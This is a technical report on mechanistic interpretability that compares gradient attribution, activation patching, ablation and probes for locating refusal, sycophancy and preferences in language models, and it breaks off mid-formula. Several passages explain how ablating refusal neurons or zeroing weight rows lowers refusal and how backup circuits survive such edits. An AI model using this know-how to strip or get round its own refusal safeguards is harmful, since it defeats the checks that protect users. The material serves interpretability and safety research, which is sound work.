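# Do gradients and interventions agree on where a language model's refusal, honesty and preferences are located?

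## What it means to locate a behavior inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Developers train the chat versions of these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, to tell the truth, and to write the kinds of reply that human raters preferred. Locating one of these behaviors means finding the parts of the network that account for it. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a network relate to what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at book length.

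Researchers use four main tools to locate a behavior in a language model. A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes when a part of the model changes slightly. Activation patching copies a part's values from one run of the model into another. Ablation removes a part's contribution. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, from the model's internal values. These tools can point to different places in the same model, partly because a claim like "refusal sits in layer 12" can mean several things.

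### The parts of a model

Almost all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers with the same design. At each token position the model keeps a running vector of a few thousand numbers, the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own). Each of the two reads the residual stream and adds its output back. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

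$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling steps. After the last layer the model converts the vector into logits.

An attention module consists of parallel heads, each carrying information from earlier token positions to the current one. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. The number of layers and heads varies between models of similar size. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers of 16 heads. A search over heads therefore covers 1,024 candidates in Llama and 672 in Gemma.

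The final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and blocks added, which is why people speak of a head's "contribution". But each head and block computes its output from what earlier ones added, so removing an early head also changes what later ones add.

A behavior can also be located in finer units, such as neurons and weight rows. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one hidden unit of an MLP block, with one set of weights that determines how strongly it activates and another that determines what it writes to the residual stream. A weight row is the set of weights that produces one output number of one matrix, in an attention module or an MLP block. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) calls these rows "neurons", so two papers about "refusal neurons" may be about different objects. Setting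 a row to zero changes the stored model and therefore every later run, whereas patching an activation changes a single run.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, a vector in activation space that need not line up with any neuron. A concept's strength in an activation is then roughly the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each dictionary entry is called a feature.

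In this report, a "component" is any part of a model that a researcher can score or change, from a whole layer down to a row or a feature. Components overlap. A direction in the residual stream usually receives input from many heads and blocks, so one researcher can locate a behavior in a direction, another can locate it in a list of heads, and both can be right.

### Turning a behavior into a number

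Gradients, patching and ablation all require a behavior metric, a single number that measures the behavior. Researchers differentiate this number to get gradients, and compare it before and after patching or ablation. They usually compute it on contrast pairs, which are two matched inputs where one elicits the behavior and the other does not.

For refusal the convenient fact is that refusals open with a few stock phrases. Nguyen and colleagues take the logit of the most probable refusal token minus the logit of the most probable compliance token. Eswar and colleagues draw up two lists of at most 40 openings each, such as "Unfortunately" and "Sure", and score the first tokens at the last position of the prompt:

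$$m(x) = \text{average logit of refusal openings} - \text{average logit of compliance openings}.$$

That is the version in their algorithm. In their prose, they use the highest logit in each list instead of the average, which can order the same prompts differently. A contrast pair could be "Explain how to pick my neighbor's lock" and "Explain how to oil my neighbor's lock". What the model computes for the shared words occurs in both runs and largely cancels. Eswar and colleagues argue that without the harmless prompt, a scoring method would mostly find rows that process any prompt.

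A metric based on a response's opening can miss a refusal, since a model can open with "Sure" and then decline. Models that write out their reasoning first need extra handling. Nguyen and colleagues had to strip the reasoning block from two models' outputs before they could find the refusal or compliance.

Honest answers have no stock opening, so the metric has to come from a question with a known answer. Barez and colleagues use honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they already believe) as their example of two behaviors to patch between. A pair of prompts for this might be "I think the capital of Australia is Canberra. What is it?" and the same text with "Sydney" in place of "Canberra". The metric is the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney" as the answer. A sharp drop in this difference from the first prompt to the second indicates deference to the user. The pair does not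 test for deliberate lies or confident guesses, so a component found with it can only be called a component for deference until it is tested on those too.

Preference training typically uses pairs of replies to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected, so a natural metric for a trained preference is the log-probability of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. But log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a long reply scores low merely because it is long. A forced choice avoids this problem. The prompt lists a short reply as A and a long one as B, the model must pick the better one, and the metric is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". The second prompt in the contrast pair swaps the two replies. The metric changes sign if the model prefers short replies, but not if it merely favors whichever reply comes first.

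### Five claims that share one wording

| Claim about a component | Method that bears on it | What may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable here | Probe | The model uses that information |
| The output is sensitive here | Gradient | A large change has the effect that a small one suggests |
| This component is necessary | Ablation, or patching in values from the prompt that does not elicit the behavior | The component produces the behavior on its own |
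| This component is sufficient | Patching in values from the prompt that does elicit it | The behavior depends on this component in normal use |
| This is the only such component | A search for alternatives, with repeated interventions | Nothing, if the search is exhaustive, which it rarely is |

A probe can read information from a layer even when the model doesn't use that information to produce the behavior. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) derives a refusal direction at each of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and then intervenes with it, checking whether the model still refuses a harmful prompt and whether injecting the direction makes it refuse an innocent one. At layer 7, harmful and innocent prompts lie 2.49 standard deviations apart, more than at the layer that passes both tests, so a probe alone would have favored layer 7. But no strength of intervention at layer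 7 passes both tests, and the paper concludes that the layer holds a correlate of harmfulness and is not where the model decides to refuse.

When components work together, one can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient, or the reverse. If either of two heads can trigger refusal, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, and an ablation study that removes one head at a time will find no effect. If refusal needs both heads, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. A claim based on patching therefore has to state the direction of the patch. Nguyen and colleagues put activations from the harmless prompt into the run on the harmful one, which tests whether refusal survives without a layer's usual values.

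Papers also use "sufficient" in more than one sense, and sufficiency in one sense does not imply sufficiency in another. Barez and colleagues test it by keeping a set of components intact, replacing everything else with reference values, and measuring how much of the behavior remains. Eswar and colleagues mean that an edit produces the behavior. They set chosen rows to zero, and the model starts to refuse. Those rows promote compliance, so the edit produces refusal by removing what counteracts it.

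A phrase like "the refusal direction" suggests uniqueness, which is the claim with the least support. Barez and colleagues point out that steering a model with one direction leaves open whether other structures also carry refusal. Eswar and colleagues have direct evidence that they do. They used two scoring methods to select sets of weight rows, and deleting either set could install refusal even though the sets overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent. They claim sufficiency and specificity, but explicitly do not claim necessity or uniqueness. By specificity they mean that deleting random rows from the same layers does not have the same effect.

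How much evidence a developer needs depends on the use. Monitoring prompts for harmful intent requires only readable information, as long as the correlation holds on new prompts. For pruning and safety editing, Eswar and colleagues consider sufficiency and specificity enough. Freezing parts of a model during fine-tuning requires more evidence. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights and traced transferable refusal mainly to MLP weights, with layers 8 to 11 repeatedly standing out. It argues that updates to such a small share of the parameters can substantially change safety behavior. Freezing those layers protects refusal only if fine-tuning cannot undo it through the other layers, which a transplant does not test. An auditor who wants to certify that a dangerous behavior is gone has the same difficulty, because disabling one known source does not rule out a second.

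### Measuring agreement

Suppose a researcher patches six components one at a time and also computes a gradient estimate of each patching effect. An effect of 0.50 means patching the component moves the metric half the distance between the metric's values on the two prompts. A negative effect means the metric moves the other way.

| Component | Patching effect | Gradient estimate | Rank by patching | Rank by gradient |
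|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.12 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 | 2 |
| E | −0.02 | −0.01 | 5 | 6 |
| F | −0.20 | 0.10 | 6 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation, which measures how nearly the pairs of values lie on a straight line, is 0.66. That sounds respectable, but component A supplies nearly all of it: without A the correlation of the other five is −0.07. The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. With $d$ for the gap between a component's two ranks and $n$ for the number of components,

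$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{6 \times 35} = 0.49.$$

People who plan to intervene usually care about the highest-ranked components. The top two are A and B by patching and A and D by gradient, so the two selections share one of three distinct components, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. The gradient estimate has the correct sign for five of the six components but the wrong sign for F, which has the third-largest effect in the table. Nguyen and colleagues warn that estimated and actual effects can differ in this way.

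The same twelve numbers therefore support both "83 percent agreement" and "33 percent agreement", so anyone reporting agreement has to name the measure. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which formalized several of these measures for explanations of input features, divides the number of shared items by the length of one list, which makes the top-two agreement here 0.50. The Jaccard overlap of the top three is 0.50 when items are ranked by signed value and 0.20 when they are ranked by absolute size, because F then displaces C on the patching list.

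An overlap should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random pairs drawn from six components have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.24, so the 0.33 above is only weak evidence of more than chance overlap. Two random selections of 1 percent from a very large pool overlap by about 0.5 percent, so the 3 to 6 percent that Eswar and colleagues found is about 6 to 12 times chance, even though it is much smaller than 0.33.

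The correlation can also be computed across prompts or across components. Barez and colleagues define agreement by correlating the estimated and measured effects of one component, or one set of components, across many prompts. The example above correlates across components. A method's estimates could correlate well with the measured effects across prompts for every head and still rank the heads incorrectly.

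### When a disagreement is informative

Research on input features ran into these problems before research on components did. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of methods that divide a prediction among input features, cite Krishna and colleagues for a median Spearman correlation below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. For images, Krishna and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between two methods that perturb regions of the picture (LIME and KernelSHAP), but 0.001 between two gradient methods that score single pixels (Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad). They suggest that the size of the unit may explain the difference, but the two pairs also use different methods, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of unit size from the effect of method.

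Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that both use the same definition of an absent feature, the same baseline, the same path between baseline and input, and the same distribution of perturbations. Otherwise the disagreement reflects those choices. Their survey leaves out mechanistic interpretability, but the rule applies fairly directly to model components. Both methods should score the same behavior metric, on the same contrast pairs, against the same baseline, for the same type of component. If one study sets heads to zero and another replaces them with values from a harmless prompt, the studies have different baselines, and their rankings can differ without either being wrong.

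Their ten-item reporting checklist also applies to studies of refusal. Such a study would state the exact output being scored, the unit and whether scores are signed or absolute, the baseline, what removal means, the path and number of steps for any method that averages gradients, and the sample size and random seeds. It would also report the method's formal guarantees, a check that scores change when the weights or training labels are randomized, tests of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes. When two methods disagree, they propose first confirming that the output and units match, then comparing the baselines and how each method treats absence, then measuring each method's approximation error against a run that uses more compute, and only then calling the disagreement substantive.

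The rule allows gradients to be compared with interventions when the gradient is used to estimate an intervention's effect, even though gradients concern small changes and interventions large ones. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two prompts' activations to estimate the activation-patching effect for the same metric, prompt pair and component. Any gap between the estimate and the activation-patching effect is therefore a measurable error, which averages 0.13 per component in the table above. The size of a gradient alone and the accuracy of a probe don't estimate this effect, so a low correlation between either of them and patching is unsurprising.

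## Measuring effects by activation patching and ablation

Activation patching measures how much the behavior metric would change if one component had the value it takes on a different prompt. Researchers use the result as the reference for estimates that take less compute, and Zhang and colleagues call interventions of this kind the "gold standard" for localization. But the result depends on choices such as which prompt supplies the new value and which run receives it, so two patching studies of the same model can disagree.

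### One patch, step by step

Take the lock example again, with picking the lock as the refused request and oiling it as the neutral one. Suppose the behavior metric is 6 in the refusing run and −4 in the neutral run. To measure one attention head, a researcher

1. runs the model on the harmless prompt, caches (saves) the head's output at every token position, and notes the metric of −4;
2. runs the model on the harmful prompt and notes the metric of 6;
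3. runs the harmful prompt again, substituting the saved output for the head's own and letting all later layers recompute;
4. normalizes the new metric:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{other}} - m_{\text{original}}}.$$

The original run receives the patch, and the other run supplies the values. If the metric falls from 6 to 3, and its value on the harmless prompt is −4, the effect is (3 − 6) / (−4 − 6) = 0.3. An effect of 0 means the swap did not change the metric, and 1 means this single swap moved the metric all the way to its value on the other prompt. If the metric rises to 8, the effect is −0.2, which means the head's usual output reduced refusal compared with its output on the harmless prompt. The effect exceeds 1 when the patched run overshoots the other prompt's value. If the two prompts have nearly the same metric before patching, the denominator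 is close to zero and the ratio means very little.

A single pair of prompts is weak evidence, so researchers average the effect over many pairs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, without the normalization. Under that definition, a head that raises refusal on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half has a contribution of zero.

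The two prompts have to line up token by token, or the saved values go into the wrong positions. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, limits its patching to word replacements and misspellings and excludes examples where the two versions differ in token count.

The choice of prompt pair also determines which components patching can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, while patching in values from an Italian translation of the prompt locates the parts that store the prompt's language. A component that behaves identically on both prompts has a measured effect of zero, however much the answer depends on it. In the lock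 pair, patching would miss a head that registers a request for instructions, because both prompts contain such a request.

The size of the patched unit also matters. Later layers receive everything through the residual stream, so replacing the entire stream after any layer, at all positions, makes the rest of the run identical to the run the activations came from. The effect is then exactly 1 at every layer, which doesn't show where the behavior is located. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream at single positions and moving on to finer units. The last step is path patching, which changes only what one chosen later component receives. This separates a head's direct influence on that component from its influence through other components.

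Patching or ablating each component takes a separate run of the model. This is manageable for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, but Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B.

### Patching a behavior out and patching it in

The steps above patch refusal out of a run that shows it. A researcher can also do the reverse, patching a component's value from the refusing run into the neutral run to see whether refusal appears. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first "noising" and the second "denoising", and they stress that the two are not symmetric. Noising tests whether the component is necessary for refusal, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

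Their toy circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". When the other prompt consists of random words, patching out identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, while patching in identifies only the neuron. Patching in the head's output isn't enough because the run that receives it still lacks the word "Peace", whereas the neuron's value already includes the result of the earlier steps.

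A component that produces refusal when patched in may therefore only transmit a decision already made. The layers that detect that the request is harmful can come much earlier.

### Two components that can each do the job

Redundancy drives the two directions further apart. Let components A and B have activations $a$ and $b$, both 1 when the model refuses and both 0 otherwise, and let the refusal metric be

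$$y = 1 - (1-a)(1-b).$$

This is a logical OR: $y$ is 1 if either component is active.

| Intervention | $y$ before | $y$ after | Normalized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing run, set $a$ to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusing run, set $b$ to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusing run, set both to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral run, set $a$ to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral run, set $b$ to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral run, set both to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

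Removing one component at a time from the refusing run has no effect, and the gradient with respect to $a$, which is $1-b$, is also zero there. Adding one at a time to the neutral run identifies both components. The single effects sum to 0 for removal and 2 for addition, while the joint effect is 1 in both cases, so summing the single effects does not give the joint effect.

If refusal requires both components, a logical AND with $y = ab$, the pattern reverses, and only the sweep that removes components finds them.

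The result of an automated search can also depend on the order in which it tests components, a problem that *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses for the AND case. A greedy search tests components in sequence and leaves in place each change that seems harmless. In the OR example, a search that started with A would set $a$ to 0, see no change, and discard A. It would then keep B, because B would now be indispensable. If it started with B, it would keep A instead. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the two patching directions to recover complete gates.

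Patching in both directions helps with simple gates, but patching one component at a time can still miss some components. Suppose refusal requires component C and at least one of A and B. Removing only A or only B from the refusing run changes nothing, because the other remains. Adding A or B to the neutral run also changes nothing, because C is absent. Only joint interventions, such as adding A and C together, show A's effect.

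### What to put in a component's place

There are several ways to ablate a component.

| Method | What replaces the usual value | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | What if this component wrote nothing? |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of prompts | What if it carried no information about this particular prompt? |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another prompt | What if it had processed a different input? |
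| Directional ablation | The same activation, minus its part along one direction | What if the activation had zero strength along this direction? |
| Weight-row zeroing | Zeros in the stored weights | What if the model could never compute this number, on any prompt? |

Resample ablation with the matched harmless prompt as the source is the same operation as patching refusal out.

Zero has no special meaning inside a network, so setting an activation to zero can do damage even when the activation carries almost no information. If a neuron's activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on every prompt, for example, later layers have adapted to a constant of about 5. Setting it to zero could do a lot of damage, whereas setting it to its mean would do almost none. But if an activation is near 0 on harmless prompts and near 10 on harmful ones, its overall average of 5 may be a value the model never produces.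 *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that both zeros and means take the model too far from activations that can actually occur, which is a reason to prefer resampling. Kramár and colleagues exclude both from their definition for the same reason.

The prompts used to compute the mean also matter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied refusal in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They patched each neuron with its average over harmless requests only, to simulate an input that had looked safe. An average over both harmful and harmless requests would have left part of the refusal signal in place. They also checked that patching one neuron barely changed the length of the residual stream vector (the average ratio exceeded 0.995 in every model). This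 is some evidence against gross damage, though one neuron among many thousands would seldom change the length much anyway.

Directional ablation works on the residual stream or another activation vector $h$. With $v$ a direction of length 1,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Directional ablation sets the strength along $v$ to zero and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. Zero is a neutral value only if harmless prompts also have a strength of about zero along $v$. If their average strength is 3, directional ablation overshoots it, so it has the same weakness as zero ablation.

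Zhang and colleagues classify pruning, which includes weight-row zeroing, as permanent ablation. Zeroing an MLP neuron's input weights silences it, while zeroing its output weights leaves it active but removes its output. Either edit has the same downstream effect as zero-ablating the neuron at every position of every prompt. In an attention module, zeroing a row can instead change which earlier tokens a head attends to. Because the edit also affects harmless prompts, a fall in refusal after zeroing a row may result from general damage to the model.

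### Why interventions disagree with one another

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied these choices one at a time on small models whose workings researchers had already studied. In GPT-2 XL, they tested which MLP layers restore a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, after the subject of the prompt is corrupted. Adding random noise to the subject's token embeddings produced a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar name, such as the Colosseum, the peak hardly stood out, and the noise peak was two to five times as high.

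They found a similar split in GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Adding noise and swapping names identified different attention heads, whichever metric they used. They missed most of the three heads that copy the answer to the output when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every technique when they changed the first two names. Every head they detected belonged to the known circuit, so the methods differed mostly in which heads they missed.

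This is partly because noise puts the model into states that never occur in training. On ordinary prompts, those copying heads give the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping the names preserves this pattern with their roles exchanged, but adding noise makes the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Under noise, a head known to help with the task even appeared to hurt it. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever the tokens allow it, and note that any ablation that feeds a model unfamiliar values raises the same concern.

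The choice of metric also causes disagreement, especially the choice between logits and probabilities. Suppose refusal and compliance were the only two possible openings. A patch that lowers the logit difference from 7 to 5 would reduce the probability of refusal from 99.9 to 99.3 percent, while the same shift from 1 to −1 would reduce it from 73 to 27 percent. On firmly refused prompts, a probability metric can therefore miss components that a logit metric detects. Zhang and Nanda found that probability metrics can also miss components that work against an answer, because if the corrupted run already gives the answer a probability of 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03.

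Logit differences can also mislead, because general damage to the model can look like a specific effect. In the lock example, a patch that damages the model so badly that all openings become about equally likely moves the logit difference from 6 to about 0, a normalized effect of 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference most when metrics conflict, but they advise checking the individual logits.

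Ablation can also change the opening words of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. In Gemma-4-31B, ablating the neurons that Li and colleagues identified reduced refusals on one set of harmful questions by 23.5 percentage points when they counted stock refusal phrases, but by only 2 points when another model judged the whole reply. On those questions, the neurons mostly controlled wording. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the reductions were 22.5 and 21 points, so ablation did change the decision.

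Patching several components at once can give different results from patching each alone. Zhang and Nanda compared joint patches of neighboring MLP layers with the sum of the single-layer effects. The peak effect of joint patching was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. They suggest that joint patching may block corrupted information from passing between the layers in a window, or that the layers may together carry out a computation that none of them performs alone. A peak from a ten-layer window is therefore evidence about the window as a whole, but only weak evidence about the layer at its center.

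### Self-repair

In the OR example, both components are active all along. A backup can also stay inactive until another component fails. A patching study then measures the failed component's effect mixed with the model's response to the damage.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this response in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. For every layer, they compared the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds directly to that logit, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit after resample ablation of the layer, when later layers can change in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating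 a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

Later layers were compensating for the ablated one. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, the two reactions together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would have a total effect of roughly 0.3. The model did this even though it was trained without dropout, the practice of disabling random units during training, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause of self-repair.

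McGrath and colleagues also use a toy model to show that ablating a component can leave the final output unchanged for two different reasons. A later component may act as a backup, supplying the missing signal when the earlier one fails, or it may always cancel the earlier one's output. A null result alone therefore can't establish whether a backup exists.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary training text. They found that repair is incomplete and varies a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. When repair overshoots, patching a useful head would show an effect with the wrong sign.

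*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that layers adjust to one another even without intervention. In five of seven open model families (all but GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi), each layer's contribution to the residual stream tended to oppose part of the previous layer's. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more. Removing the contribution made the next layer write partly in the removed direction, particularly early in the network. Patrawala and colleagues caution that such extreme changes create states absent from training, and that the compensation may come from a separate repair mechanism. Either way, the measured effect of ablating a single layer includes the next layer's response.

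Refusal also has backups. Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, report redundant refusal features in two chat models that stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. Li and colleagues designed their search of vision-language models to account for such backups. In each round, they use a probe to screen about a million neurons for ones whose activity separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. They then test the 500 highest-ranked candidates by mean ablation on 250 harmful requests, and confirm a neuron only if it affects refusal significantly more than a comparison group of 300 other neurons does. In the next round, they silence the confirmed neurons and repeat every step, including training the probe.

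| Model | Neurons confirmed in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 22 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50 | 55 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 | 29 | 30 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40 | 1 | 10 |
| All ten models together | 539 | 215 | 127 |

The first round found between 38 and 78 percent of the neurons eventually confirmed in each model. In Gemma, the third round confirmed as many neurons as the second, so there is no sign that the search was nearly complete. Intervening on all of a model's confirmed neurons at once lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same sources, but in most models, most refusals remained.

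The neurons found in later rounds may not all be dormant backups. The probe leaves 1,800 to 2,300 candidates and each round tests only 500, so later rounds also include neurons that hadn't been tested before. Showing that the later neurons were dormant would require patching them in the intact model and finding no effect. Li and colleagues report the effect on refusal for the three rounds combined, so their result doesn't show how much the later neurons contribute.

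### What "ground truth" can mean

Kramár and colleagues call the patching effect the ground truth that their gradient estimates approximate. This is right in the limited sense that the effect has one exact, reproducible value once a researcher fixes the model, the prompt pairs, the component, the run that receives the patch, the replacement value and the metric. That value does not by itself establish where refusal is located, because it can change with these choices. In the OR example, component A has an effect of exactly 0 or 1, depending on which run receives the patch.

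Because models can self-repair, McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that produces the behavior in the intact model or the circuit that takes over after an ablation. More precise measurement can't settle this, and the answer probably has to depend on the purpose. Explaining an ordinary refusal requires the direct contributions in the undisturbed run, while finding out whether refusal would survive damage to the model requires the total effect, including all compensation.

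*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes strong evidence as a pattern of results: patching restores the behavior, ablation removes it, replacing the original circuit with a simpler one preserves it, and all three results hold on prompts not used in the search. Redundant components don't fit this pattern when tested one at a time. For example, patching in component A can restore refusal even though the model still refuses when A alone is ablated. Only ablating A and B together shows that refusal depended on the pair.

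## Estimating effects with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component and every contrast pair. A model with 32 layers, each containing 32 attention heads and one MLP block, has 1,056 such components, so 256 contrast pairs require 270,336 patched runs. Testing every combination of components is infeasible. According to *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a complete account of $n$ components requires $2^n$ runs, which is more than a million for only 20 components.

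Gradients avoid most of this computation. Backpropagation, the algorithm developers use to train neural networks, gives the derivative of one output number with respect to every activation and weight in a single backward pass, which takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs. Researchers have built various scores from these derivatives by multiplying them by different quantities and evaluating them at different points. These choices determine which intervention, if any, a score estimates.

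### Gradient magnitude

The simplest score is the size of the derivative itself. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, computes it for the weights $W_i$ of component $i$ and averages over $B$ batches of examples:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\,\lVert\nabla_{W_i}L_b\rVert.$$

Here $L_b$ is the loss on batch $b$, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared derivatives. Dividing by the square root of $N_i$, the number of weights, stops large components from scoring high just because of their size. The calculation needs only examples with known answers and gives each component one non-negative score. Other versions use activations instead of weights, or a behavior metric instead of the loss.

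Gradient magnitude does not estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation, because it does not take the replacement value into account. Suppose the refusal metric has a derivative of 5 with respect to head A's activation and 0.1 with respect to head B's. Gradient magnitude ranks A far above B. But if A's activation differs by 0.01 between the harmful and the harmless prompt, and B's differs by 20, patching would change the metric by about 0.05 for A and about 2 for B.

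A component's gradient magnitude can change when the model's behavior doesn't. If a developer halves a neuron's activation and doubles the weights applied to it, every output stays the same, but the derivative with respect to that activation doubles. Gradient magnitude also has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a component that promotes refusal from one that works against it.

### Multiplying the gradient by a change

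Multiplying the gradient by the activation turns a rate into an estimated effect. For an activation vector $a$ and behavior metric $m$, the score is

$$a\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

which estimates how far the metric would fall if a researcher set the activation to zero. It needs one prompt and returns a signed number. It also inherits the weakness of zero ablation, so a neuron with a nearly constant activation can score high.

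Attribution patching uses the component's activation on the other prompt as the reference instead of zero. Neel Nanda proposed it in 2023, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, present it as a first-order Taylor expansion of activation patching. If $a$ is the activation in the run that would receive the patch, and $a'$ is the activation in the other run, then

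$$m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{original}}\;\approx\;(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{original run}}.$$

In the lock example, a researcher runs the harmless and harmful prompts, saves all activations from both, and makes one backward pass from the metric on the harmful prompt. Each component's score is then the dot product of its change in activation and its gradient, which requires no further runs. Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the harmful prompt and (0, 2) on the harmless one, and the gradient is (1, −0.5). The score is (−2)(1) + (1)(−0.5) = −2.5. The metric changes by −10 from the harmful prompt to the harmless one, so the normalized estimate is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that the actual patch gave. The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation, so its error depends on how nonlinear the metric is.

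The gradient has to come from the run that would receive the patch. A gradient from the refusing run estimates the effect of patching refusal out, and one from the neutral run estimates the effect of patching it in, so estimating both effects takes two backward passes.

The same idea applies to connections between components, called edges. A component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so one gradient at that input can be used for every edge leading into it. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies this gradient by the difference in the sending component's output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), EAP needs only a small constant number of passes instead of one run per edge.

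Attribution patching fails where the gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues give the example of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the unpatched model's. Before any patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and every component gets a score of zero. Refusal probabilities have nearly the same problem on prompts the model firmly refuses, because they barely change when the logits do.

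### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for input features, deals with flat spots by averaging the gradient over the whole path between the two values:

$$(a'-a)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a+t(a'-a)}dt.$$

If only this component's activation moves along the path, and later components recompute as usual, the integral exactly equals the activation-patching effect. But each component then needs its own path with several runs along it, which takes more compute than patching it. In practice, researchers move many activations at once and use the same runs to compute gradients for all components, so each component's average gradient comes from runs in which other activations have partly changed too.

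Hanna and colleagues do this in EAP-IG, the edge version. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, which are the vectors that represent the words when they enter the model, and take gradients at $T$ blends. With $x$ for the embeddings of the original prompt and $x'$ for those of the other, the score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

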